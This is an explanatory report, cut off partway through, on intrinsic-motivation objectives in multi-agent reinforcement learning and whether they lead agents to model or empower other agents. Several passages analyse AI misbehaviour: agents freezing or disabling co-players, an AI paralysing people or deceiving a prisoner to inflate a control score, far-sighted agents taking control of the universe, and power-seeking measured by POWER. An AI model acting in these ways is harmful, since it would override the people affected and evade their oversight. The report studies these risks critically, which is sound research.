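# Open-ended motivation and the emergence of models of other agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

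## The question and the ideas it rests on

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Designers usually give each agent a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Some researchers instead give the agent a general drive, such as to keep many future options open or to seek what it has not yet seen, and study the behaviour that follows.

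Other agents can easily be the most changeable part of such an environment. An agent with a general drive might therefore come to model them, which means picking up information about what they can do, want or believe, and using it to predict their actions. A further hope is that such an agent will also work well with others, and eventually with people. But cooperation differs from alignment. Agents cooperate when they act so that those involved do better together. An agent is aligned when it acts as the affected people would want. Two burglars who trust each other can cooperate very well, but they aren't aligned in this sense, because the people they steal from wouldn't want them to do it.

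### Learning from reward

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe the standard model of a single learner. At each step the agent is in some state, say a position in a maze, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected total reward,

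$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of a state is the total that the agent can expect from there onwards. Often the agent has only a partial observation of the state, as a robot has only what its camera points at.

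The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional part of a reinforcement learning agent. An agent can learn a good policy without a separate component for predicting what happens next, so it does not need one for predicting other agents either.

In a Markov game, the next state depends on the actions of all the agents together, and each agent has its own reward function. Du and colleagues describe two difficulties with this setting. The first is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations per step. The second is that when one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others, and a move that worked early in training may fail later with the same partner. The simplest approach is to let every agent learn alone and treat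 the others as part of a fixed environment, but performance suffers because the others are learning too.

In a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, and in a competitive game one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games combine shared and conflicting interests. They include social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. For example, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player then gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does. Du and colleagues use "co-player" for the other agents in team and mixed-motive games. This report uses it for any other agent in the same environment, including opponents.

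### Rewards without a task

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives the example of a student who does mathematics homework for the grade, which is an extrinsic motive, and a classmate who does it because it is interesting, which is an intrinsic one. The distinction has to be more precise for a machine. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden facts about the environment. An intrinsic objective is therefore a reward computed from the agent's own experience or possible futures, with no outside task. Engineers often use a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if agents with a mixed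 reward start to cooperate, the task may be the cause.

Many of these objectives rest on mutual information, which a coin can illustrate. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and the face of a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. The mutual information between an action $A$ and an outcome $O$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that disappears once one knows the action:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O\mid A).$$

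Suppose an agent lays a coin on a table, heads or tails up with equal probability, and looks at it later. Without knowing the action, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the face. Knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between the action and the face is one bit. If the agent can only choose which hand to toss the coin with, the face is just as uncertain, but knowing the hand doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. If the agent lays the coin clumsily, so that it turns over one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

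Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv built an objective on this quantity in 2005 and called it empowerment: the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its own later observations. In the notation of Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*,

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \max_{p(a)} I(A_{t:T};\,O_T),$$

where $A_{t:T}$ is a sequence of actions from now until time $T$, $O_T$ is the observation at that time, and the maximum runs over every possible way of distributing probability among the action sequences. The measure combines control with variety. A flickering screen offers variety without control, and a locked cell offers little of either.

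*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a world without chance, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid may be able to step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In one step from the middle of an open floor it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment leaves the corner. In two steps from the middle, the agent can follow 25 action sequences, but many finish in the same place, so it can reach only 13 squares and its empowerment is 3.70 bits.

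The maximisation in the formula scores a state by what the agent could do there; the agent does not then try out all 13 squares. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about a person who shares an environment with a robot. The maximising behaviour is used to score the person's situation, not to predict what the person will do. The paper's calculation also averages over the robot's possible actions. So when other agents are present, an agent's empowerment depends on what they are likely to do, which is the basis for the idea that such an agent has reason to predict them.

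With several agents, one must also specify whose empowerment each agent acts to increase. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) distinguishes an egoistic policy, under which an agent increases its own empowerment, from an altruistic one, under which it increases that of another specified agent. The altruistic agent acts to give the other agent more influence over its own future, not to gain influence over that agent.

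Future state maximisation is a close relative that replaces information with a plain count. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulate discs that move on a plane, each with a ring of 40 sensors that register whether other discs block the view. At every step a disc has five possible moves. For each move $\alpha$ it works out the views it could have over the next four steps, collects the distinct ones in a set $S_\alpha$, and picks the move with the largest

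$$W_\alpha = |S_\alpha|.$$

A move that leads to four different views scores higher than one that leads to the same two views repeatedly. The count includes every view along the way, whereas the usual form of empowerment depends only on the end point.

POWER (Turner and colleagues, 2021) is another measure of an agent's options. It averages the value of a state over many possible goals, assuming the agent pursues each one optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that empowerment needs an arbitrary time horizon, and gives examples of two states with equal empowerment at every horizon although one allows more control over the path taken. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER depends on which goals are included in the average. It also points out that a state can have high POWER because it gives the agent high reward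 whatever the agent does, even though the agent has no control there. Both objections seem right, so a finding that agents "keep their options open" under one measure may not hold under another.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, go further and propose that the aim of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. In the version Kiefer sets out, unpredictability in the next state can add to the reward even when the agent cannot control it. Empowerment subtracts that uncontrolled unpredictability, so the two objectives can assign different values to the presence of an erratic neighbour.

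Curiosity objectives look at what the agent has experienced or learned, and no longer at what it could do. The simplest is a novelty reward, a reward for reaching states seldom or never seen before. Aubret and colleagues give it as

$$r = \frac{1}{N(s')},$$

where $N(s')$ is the number of visits so far to the new state $s'$. The first visit earns 1 and the tenth earns 0.1. This works on a small grid. It breaks down with camera images, because the agent almost never receives exactly the same image twice, and researchers then resort to approximate counts.

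Another option is to reward surprise. The agent predicts the next state, $\hat{s}'$, and earns the squared error of the prediction,

$$r = \lVert f(s') - f(\hat{s}') \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ turns raw observations into a shorter list of features. Such an agent has a well-known weakness. Put it near a source of random noise and it may stay there and watch, since noise never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the white-noise or noisy-TV problem, and Belikov notes that novelty rewards can suffer from it too.

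A learning-progress reward is a reward for experience on which the agent's predictions are improving. If $e_k$ is the prediction error on some event before the agent updates its model, and $e_{k+1}$ is the error on the same event afterwards, the reward is

$$r = e_k - e_{k+1}.$$

An agent rewarded for improvement gets no lasting reward from pure noise, because practice does not help, and none from a thoroughly familiar room. But Aubret and colleagues point out that improvement is hard to measure in complex environments, where it depends on small samples and on how well each update happens to work.

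Curiosity and empowerment motivate different behavior. Salge and colleagues observe that an agent in a highly empowered state may have no incentive to explore the rest of the world, even if it knows little about it. A curious agent would move on. In their 2023 survey, Aubret and colleagues knew of no successful use of empowerment for exploration in complex deep-learning environments.

### When learning is open-ended

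*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system is open-ended, for a given observer, if the things it produces remain both novel and learnable. This definition concerns what a system produces, whatever its motive, so an agent without a task is not necessarily open-ended. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* uses the term less strictly, presenting intrinsic motivation as an engineered reward that leads to open-ended learning.

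The observer in this definition has a statistical model and keeps training it on the system's products, which might be designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error that the observer makes about product $T$ after seeing the products up to time $t$. Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, some still less predictable product always lies ahead:

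$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Learnability requires that a longer history always makes a given later product easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that only the individual specks are new. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, novelty may continue but learnability fails, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse cannot learn from the designs and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them.

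Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the timescale. AdA, an agent DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended only over that period.

An intrinsic objective does not guarantee that an agent meets this standard. Belikov argues that an agent can exhaust or exploit a fixed objective, for instance by cycling forever among a few behaviours that score well. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) requires an environment in which the agent continually needs new useful information to keep improving. Neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite set of actions ensures this. Co-players might keep an agent learning where a fixed objective might not, because, as Hughes and colleagues note, the best strategy for each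 agent keeps shifting when several learn at once, potentially without end.

In open-ended learning, new behaviours or problems keep appearing and no final task ends the process. Researchers can learn almost nothing about open-endedness from a brief experiment with curious agents in a small fixed world, though they can learn a good deal about curiosity.

### Grades of other-modelling

Other-modelling means holding and using information about another agent that predicts what it will do. This information can be crude or subtle, and some methods use none. For example, the egoistic policy in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* chooses its action as if every other agent's action were fixed at zero.

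Predicting movement is the least demanding form of modelling other agents. Each disc in Charlesworth and Turner's basic simulation predicts that all the others will keep moving straight at normal speed. This is slightly wrong, since the others turn too, but it works well once the group moves together. The programmers built in this prediction rule and the discs did not learn it, so the simulation cannot show that a model of others emerges.

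An invented case illustrates the grades above this one. Two robots share a warehouse, and one must plan around the other.

- If it can infer a lasting trait, such as skill, it will expect a partner that dropped boxes yesterday to drop boxes today, in a different aisle and with different boxes.
- If it can infer a goal, it will expect a partner that is heading for the charger to find another route when a pallet blocks the usual one. Extending the partner's present path would not give that prediction.
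- If it can infer a belief, it will expect a partner that was away when someone moved the charger to go to the old place. Knowing the goal and the true layout would give the wrong answer.

Simpler explanations of the behavior are always possible. A robot that has only learned "partners go back to where they last charged" also passes the test with the moved charger, and only further variations of the scene would reveal this. A network can also hold information without using it. To check whether it holds a fact, such as a partner's skill, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read that fact from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the fact can be read there, but not whether the agent's choices depend on it.

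### Four links in the claim

The idea that a general drive leads to models of others, and that these models lead to cooperative or aligned agents, depends on four separate claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The objective makes other agents matter.** The agent earns more intrinsic reward if it takes its co-players into account than if it ignores them. For a small, fully specified world one can settle this on paper, with no learning involved. But an incentive to predict others does not ensure that an agent learns to do so. Training may never find the best policy, or it may find a reflex, such as "keep away from anything that moves", that earns nearly as much.

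2. **Learning then builds a model of them.** Evidence for this has to come from agents that started without such a model, and it is stronger if their predictions hold up with unfamiliar partners. Even an excellent model leaves the agent's conduct open, since a chess player studies an opponent in order to win. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) reports that researchers have proposed coupled empowerment, which takes account of another agent's options as well as one's own, as a drive for either supportive or antagonistic behaviour.

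3. **The agent uses the model to cooperate.** In the social dilemma above, a player who correctly predicts that the partner will cooperate can earn 5 points by defecting. Good prediction makes betrayal safer as well as trust. Nor can one argue backwards from cooperation to modelling, because agents can fall into step by following simple rules. To establish this link, an experimenter would have to remove or alter the model and see cooperation change.

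4. **The cooperation extends to people.** Agents that do well together may do so at the expense of everyone outside the group, as a cartel does. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, add that agents with no wish to cause harm can still push one another into a situation where harming others becomes necessary. Help for one person may also cost another, which is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), where a fall in a person's empowerment serves as the measure of lost agency. Even that measure leaves something out. As *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out, empowerment has no connection to any reward, so it cannot reveal how much of what people actually want is still within their reach.

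## The argument that valuing many futures requires predicting other agents

Two proposals from internet forums apply the idea of a general drive to a future AI with great influence over people. Jacob Cannell proposed that such an AI should maximise the empowerment of others, which Franzmeyer and colleagues had already tried in small simulated worlds. Designers would not need to teach the AI human values in detail, because health, money, knowledge and friends make almost any long-term goal easier to achieve.

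The discussion below *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, another forum user's reply to Cannell, makes the reasoning more precise. Suppose a person values a future as a discounted sum of how good each moment is. The claim is that, for planning, empowerment approximates this sum for any reasonable preferences. The approximation becomes exact only as the discount factor approaches 1, when a good dinner tonight counts for no more than one in a thousand years, and few people have preferences like that. According to the same discussion, agents with a discount factor of 1 all have the same best plan, which is to take control of the universe.

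Cannell takes it as obvious that a capable AI will learn a model of the world that includes itself and other agents. It would probably use its model of itself as a template for the others, much as a chess player guesses the opponent's reply by asking what they would play in that position. Because Cannell assumes these models rather than arguing that they emerge from the drive, the proposal is not evidence that they do. Given such models, a selfish AI and an altruistic one would differ only in whose empowerment they calculate. Cannell concedes that the two would behave alike at first, because both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources.

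According to the reply, an AI of this kind might paralyse people to protect their range of possible actions, or forbid them to do anything that narrows it, such as retiring to live alone in the mountains. It proposes that the AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe over the long run. The time span is essential because burning down a forest produces many new states immediately but prevents many more that the forest would have produced later.

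Diversity here means more than frequent change, which the author illustrates by contrasting the string 1010101010 with 0123456789. Entropy captures this difference, at 1 bit per symbol for the first string and 3.32 for the second. But the author also wants a cat and a chair to count as more different than a cat and a dog, and entropy treats all distinct states alike. Making that distinction requires a measure of distance between states, and the post gives no formula for one. An AI that maximised diversity under a bad measure could do a great deal of damage.

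### Whose futures count

An agent can value the variety of its own reachable futures or the variety of the world's states, and other agents' futures matter to it directly only in the second case. Suppose a robot shares a yard with a dog, and each can reach four places. A narrow objective that covers only the robot's position has four reachable outcomes, or 2 bits, while a broad one that covers both positions has sixteen, or 4 bits. Tying up the dog leaves the narrow objective at 2 bits but lowers the broad one from 4 to 2. A robot with the narrow objective therefore loses nothing by tying up the dog, and gains if the dog gets in its way.

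The broad objective values the dog's freedom, but only as a source of variety. Under it, a machine that shuffles a block among 32 places would be worth more. To prevent this kind of substitution, the diversity proposal also counts a system's causal power, meaning the number of qualitatively different changes it causes in its surroundings. That helps only if the measure of qualitative difference is good.

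An objective for a whole group also doesn't necessarily make its members take account of each other. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that maximise the entropy of their average distribution over states. Each agent can cover all the states as evenly as possible and ignore the others, or the agents can divide the states among themselves. With two robots and four rooms, both arrangements score 2 bits, though only the second involves coordination. Under an objective based on the robots' joint positions, two robots that each covered all the rooms independently would score 4 bits, and two that divided the rooms would score 2.

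### What a prediction is worth

The incentive to predict others follows from a short piece of information theory. Let $U$ be the agent's action, $Z$ the other agent's action and $Y$ what the agent observes afterwards. Suppose $U$ and $Z$ are independent, as when both agents move at once without a signal. One can split the information that $U$ carries about $Y$ and $Z$ together in two ways:

$$I(U;Z) + I(U;Y\mid Z) = I(U;Y) + I(U;Z\mid Y).$$

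Independence makes the first term zero, and the last term cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(U;Y\mid Z) \ge I(U;Y).$$

The agent's actions carry at least as much information about the outcome, and often more, once one takes the other agent's action as known.

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) gives the equivalent result for empowerment. It calls the information available to the agent its context, and averages the agent's empowerment over the contexts it may meet. Knowing the context can never lower the maximum, because the agent can always ignore it. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* adds that an agent needs this context-dependent version to guide its choices by empowerment, because it has to tell one state of the environment from another.

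Klyubin and colleagues also suggest how an agent could find a useful context without a teacher. The agent records its actions and sensor readings in a memory with a limited number of states, and searches for the memory that raises its empowerment most. It can estimate this gain from its own experience. If a co-player causes most of the agent's uncertainty, the best memory will presumably keep track of that co-player. This is the closest the theoretical argument comes to an account of how a model of another agent could arise from the drive itself.

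A staircase light with a switch at each end makes a convenient example. It is an invented illustration, with no experiment behind it, and it shows the effect at its strongest. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, so

$$Y = U \oplus Z,$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or" (XOR). The agent sets one switch, another agent sets the other, and neither can see the other's switch. If the other agent decides by tossing a fair coin that the agent cannot see, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does. The agent has 0 bits of control. If it can predict the other switch with 90% accuracy, it gets the light it intended nine times in ten and has 0.53 bits, the same as for the clumsily laid coin in the earlier example. If it knows the other switch for certain, it has 1 bit.

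For a prediction accuracy $q$, the control is $1 - H(q)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. This curve is flat near chance. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy adds 0.03 bits, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.47. So an agent that knows nothing about its co-player gets almost no reward for its first small improvements in prediction, and may never make the larger ones.

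The inequality also has a loophole. An agent that sees the other switch only after acting can still work out from the light how it set its own switch, so $I(U;Y\mid Z)$ is again 1 bit, even though the agent could not have turned the light on deliberately. Klyubin and colleagues' practical version avoids this problem because its context consists of the agent's past actions and observations.

Most co-players interfere less completely than the one on the staircase. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise on the channel between an agent's actions and its own future state. In the simplest one-dimensional case, the formula reduces to

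$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N+J}\right),$$

where $S$ is the strength of the agent's own effect, $N$ the sensor noise and $J$ the interference from others. With $S = 3$ and $N = 1$, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment when alone and half a bit when $J = 2$. The method supplies each agent with the others' variability, so the calculation shows what interference costs, and not that an agent would learn to anticipate it.

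### Freezing pays as well as predicting

The agent on the staircase could also jam the other agent's switch in the off position. The light would then follow the first agent's switch, giving that agent 1 bit of control. This is the same as with perfect prediction and more than the 0.53 bits it can get from 90% accuracy, and it would never have to predict the other agent again. The objective rewards both modelling the other agent and immobilising its switch, and if both are possible, the choice depends on which is easier and more reliable. A trustworthy promise from the other agent to leave its switch alone would also give the first agent 1 bit, so the score does not distinguish between disabling the switch and agreeing that it won't be used.

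Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, analyse the same structure as a problem in physics. Their controller can leave a two-state system alone or flip it. Without knowing the state, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty about the system at all, and with that knowledge it can remove all of it. Their general result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

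Here $\Delta H$ is the reduction in uncertainty, "closed" means that the controller can act on information about the system, "open" means that it cannot, and $I(X;C)$ is the amount of that information. Each bit of information about the system therefore allows at most one extra bit of control. But they point out that the controller would not need the information if it could force different starting states into a common one, for example by jamming a switch.

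An agent that values its own empowerment has some reason to leave others free. A co-player that opens whichever of four doors the agent asks for gives it 2 bits of influence that a paralysed one could not. Cannell similarly argues that in a social world, much of an agent's ability to control the future depends on other agents. This gives the agent reason to protect co-players who are useful and obliging, but little reason to protect those who get in its way.

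An objective over the world's states would penalize jamming a switch, because two free switches have four joint positions and jamming one leaves only two. But in this example the agent can keep the maximum variety by leaving that switch alone, so it has no reason to predict anything. It does have a reason when it could destroy other agents' options by accident, for instance by locking a gate just before someone needs to go through it. Such situations must arise constantly in a crowded world, and the diversity proposal requires the AI to weigh every action for such losses. Its author hoped to rely less on models of people because such models miss things and an AI might alter people to fit them. The proposal probably still needs models of what people will do, even if it puts off modelling what they want.

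Researchers have seen agents choose to immobilise what they could have merely watched. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, placed an agent in a grid with an empty room and a room of moving particles. In the larger version the grid was 15 squares wide, the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area, and five particles moved about. It could "tag" a particle, which stopped it for good. The outcome depended on the intrinsic reward:

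- A reward for keeping its beliefs about the world concentrated on a few states led the agent to find the particles and stop them.
- A reward for gaining information led it to find the particles and watch them.
- A reward for unsurprising observations often led it to hide in the empty room.

The belief-based reward also led agents to stop a bouncing box in a 3D room and to shoot the monsters in a video game, even though killing them earned no reward. A variant with an added information reward tended to pin the box against a wall without stopping it completely. In these experiments, an agent had to model the moving objects, including those out of view, before it had any reason to stop them.

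The particles moved at random, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when the moving things are agents. Rhinehart and colleagues also tested an empowerment method for comparison, and it did not take control of the objects either, so the staircase case may not describe what trained empowerment agents do. But they warn that several robots with the belief-based reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that such an agent might trap or destroy living things unless it estimated that cooperation would leave it less uncertain.

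### Competence as a reason to predict

A theorem about general competence offers another route from wide-ranging aims to a predictive model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. Its failure rate $\delta$ means that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices alone, one can then recover the probability $P$ of any transition in its environment to within

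$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice indicates which goal is more achievable, and together the choices give an estimate of the probability of a transition. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one, on goals of up to 101 steps, must still encode the probability of a 50% transition to within 0.1. An agent concerned only with the next step need not contain a model of these transitions.

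If a co-player has fixed habits, those habits are part of how the environment changes, and a model of the environment has to include them. However, the theorem assumes that the agent observes everything, which is false if the co-player has private beliefs, and that the transition probabilities never change, which is false if the co-player is still learning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. A co-player that is still learning is a separate problem.

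The argument has two further gaps. The bound allows large relative errors for rare events, so an agent could meet it without learning that a partner betrays it once in a thousand rounds. And the theorem is about agents that can pursue any goal someone gives them, but an agent that seeks novelty or keeps its options open may never become that capable.

### Unpredictable agents as a distraction

Curiosity changes the incentives because a curious agent gains from things it cannot yet predict. If the agent is rewarded for prediction error, it earns the most on the staircase with a co-player that keeps tossing coins. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this noisy-TV problem back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Schmidhuber also proposed the first remedy, the learning-progress reward.

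In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) explain the problem as a confusion of two kinds of uncertainty. More data can remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. The test environment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) separates the two. In one half of a 30-by-30 grid the observations are learnable, and in the other half every visit produces 200 new random bits. The prediction error there stays at about 7.07 or more however long the agent trains.

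*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the noisy-TV problem by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. The paper adds that things that are not random can cause the same trouble if the agent's learning algorithm is poor or it sees too little. For co-players, this matters more than randomness, because a partner who follows a plan too complicated for the agent to grasp can hold its attention as a television would, and teach it just as little.

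Agents can also produce the noise themselves. Hou and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, a standard task with a car in a valley, by adding an action that froze the car's true state and showed the agent random numbers. One curiosity method, which uses only features the agent's actions can affect, covered 91% of the possible states without the extra action and 13% with it. Their learning-progress method fell only from 77% to 67%, though several other methods explored more when there was no noise. A co-player that responds erratically to provocation would tempt an agent in the same way as the extra action.

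Learning progress looks like a better foundation than empowerment for modelling other agents. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found that it directs an agent's attention to complex but learnable behaviour. But such an agent has no further interest in a co-player it can already predict, and learning progress gives it no reason to act on the model it has built. Empowerment does give an agent a reason to use a good model, but little reward for starting one. Cannell answers that curiosity follows from empowerment, since an agent must understand the world before it can steer it. That seems right for an agent that plans far ahead, but is less clear for one that is already in a comfortable position and looks only a few steps ahead.

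The table applies each objective to the staircase light. Except in one row, the agent's reward depends only on the light.

| Objective | Co-player that stays unpredictable | Co-player the agent can learn to predict | Co-player whose switch the agent has jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits of control | Up to 1 bit as predictions improve | 1 bit |
| State counting | Two possible views | Two possible views | Two possible views |
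| State entropy of the light | 1 bit, whatever the agent does | 1 bit if the agent varies the light | 1 bit if the agent varies its own switch |
| State entropy of both switches | Up to 2 bits | Up to 2 bits | At most 1 bit |
| Prediction error | Lasting reward, though the agent never learns | Reward until it can predict the co-player | Almost none |
| Learning progress | Little or none, so the agent loses interest | Reward while predictions improve | Almost none |

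State counting gives the agent no reason to predict the other switch, because the light has two possible states even when the agent's prediction is wrong. In a richer world, an agent can have a reason to predict its neighbours, because misjudging them may lead it into a corner with few views left.

### Objections to protecting other agents' options

An AI that is supposed to protect other agents' options has to decide what counts as an agent. There is no generally accepted test for picking out the agents in a region of matter, and it is unclear whether a company or an ant colony should count. One suggestion in the discussion below *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* is to empower anything outside the AI in proportion to the evidence that it is an agent. This avoids a sharp boundary, but it would reward anyone who manufactured convincing evidence, for instance by running a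 million chatbots. The AI would also have to decide what to do when protecting one person's options would harm a bystander.

Even after the agents are identified, one can divide up their options in different ways. A person who changes a banknote into coins has more ways to pay but can't buy anything new. The diversity proposal doesn't need a list of agents, but it does need a measure of how different two states are, and one can choose that measure in different ways too.

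An optimiser might also produce only an imitation of agency. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change mutual information, so four buttons that lead to four different disasters give a person 2 bits of control, as four good careers would. One of Cannell's critics imagined a person in front of a machine that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. That person's measured control would be enormous, but they would have no way to use it. If the AI instead measured control as people perceive it, it could raise the score by lying to them, for example by telling a prisoner that the locked door is open.

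Cannell anticipated part of this objection. Some sequence of keystrokes would transfer a fortune in cryptocurrency to any given person, but the person could never find that sequence, so a realistic measure should not count the money as within reach. This is a good reply to the encrypting machine, but it demands more of the AI, which would need to know what people believe and what they could work out. A version of other-empowerment that resists facsimiles therefore needs belief modelling, the most difficult grade of other-modelling described earlier.

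The remaining objection is that people do not want only options. They deliberately give some up when they spend their savings, make promises and have children. Simple empowerment agents keep their options instead. In the grid world of *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), they move to an accessible state with the most empowerment and tend to stay there, leaving much of the arena unvisited. By contrast, agents that maximise the variety of paths they actually take, as in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), explore widely when they have plenty of energy and become more single-minded when it runs low. An assistant that tries to preserve a person's options can also stop that person from giving them up. Another of Cannell's critics pointed to a lunar-landing game in which an AI copilot tended to hover and prevent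 the landing when it put too much weight on the human pilot's empowerment.

Cannell replied that the game is too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work ahead on the surface, the pilot would need to land safely to keep options open. That is probably true of the lander, but it does not help someone who wants to give up options for good. For preferences about the near future, Cannell accepts that the AI should learn what people value. This is a substantial concession, because the idea was originally attractive for not requiring the AI to know that.

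The diversity proposal gives a different answer. People sometimes need fewer options in order to choose at all, and an AI could seldom be sure that a hermit's retreat to the mountains was bad for the hermit or for the world. This uncertainty would leave people room to live as they like. But if it is the hermit's only protection, that protection would weaken as the AI became better at predicting people.

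## Calculations of how agents value each other's options

Another agent's freedom can help or hinder an agent, depending on what the two agents want. In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) calculated which happens when a simulated human and a simulated AI share a small grid. They measured options by POWER, which averages over possible goals. On grids this small, a program can find the best policy for any given goal, so the results don't depend on how well the agents learned. They follow from the set-up, apart from some sampling error in the average over goals.

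### POWER for one agent

A reward function $R$ assigns a reward to every state and stands for one possible goal. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the value of the state to an agent that pursues $R$ as well as possible. Subtracting $R(s)$ means that the agent gets no credit for where it already stands. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

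In these calculations each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead picks the best of the $n$ states within reach, and the highest of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$ on average. On a 3-by-3 grid, the five squares within reach from the middle give a POWER of about 0.83, and the three from a corner give 0.75. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its empowerment would be zero, but its POWER is still 0.5 because it receives that state's reward.

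The ranking of squares also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Harris found that in a maze, a very short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent has the most POWER at a few squares near the centre. Several far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few squares, though a calculation with one agent cannot confirm this.

### Adding a second agent

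With two agents, the value of a state to one depends on what the other does. One could assume that each plays the best response to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, but a game often has several equilibria and POWER would then have several values. The two researchers avoid this by training the agents in turn:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI. The two can be identical, unrelated or something in between.
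2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random. This represents people before anyone has built a capable AI.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Calculate what each agent can expect from every starting state when both follow these policies.
5. Repeat for many pairs and take the average.

For the human this gives

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(s\mid \pi_H,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\big],$$

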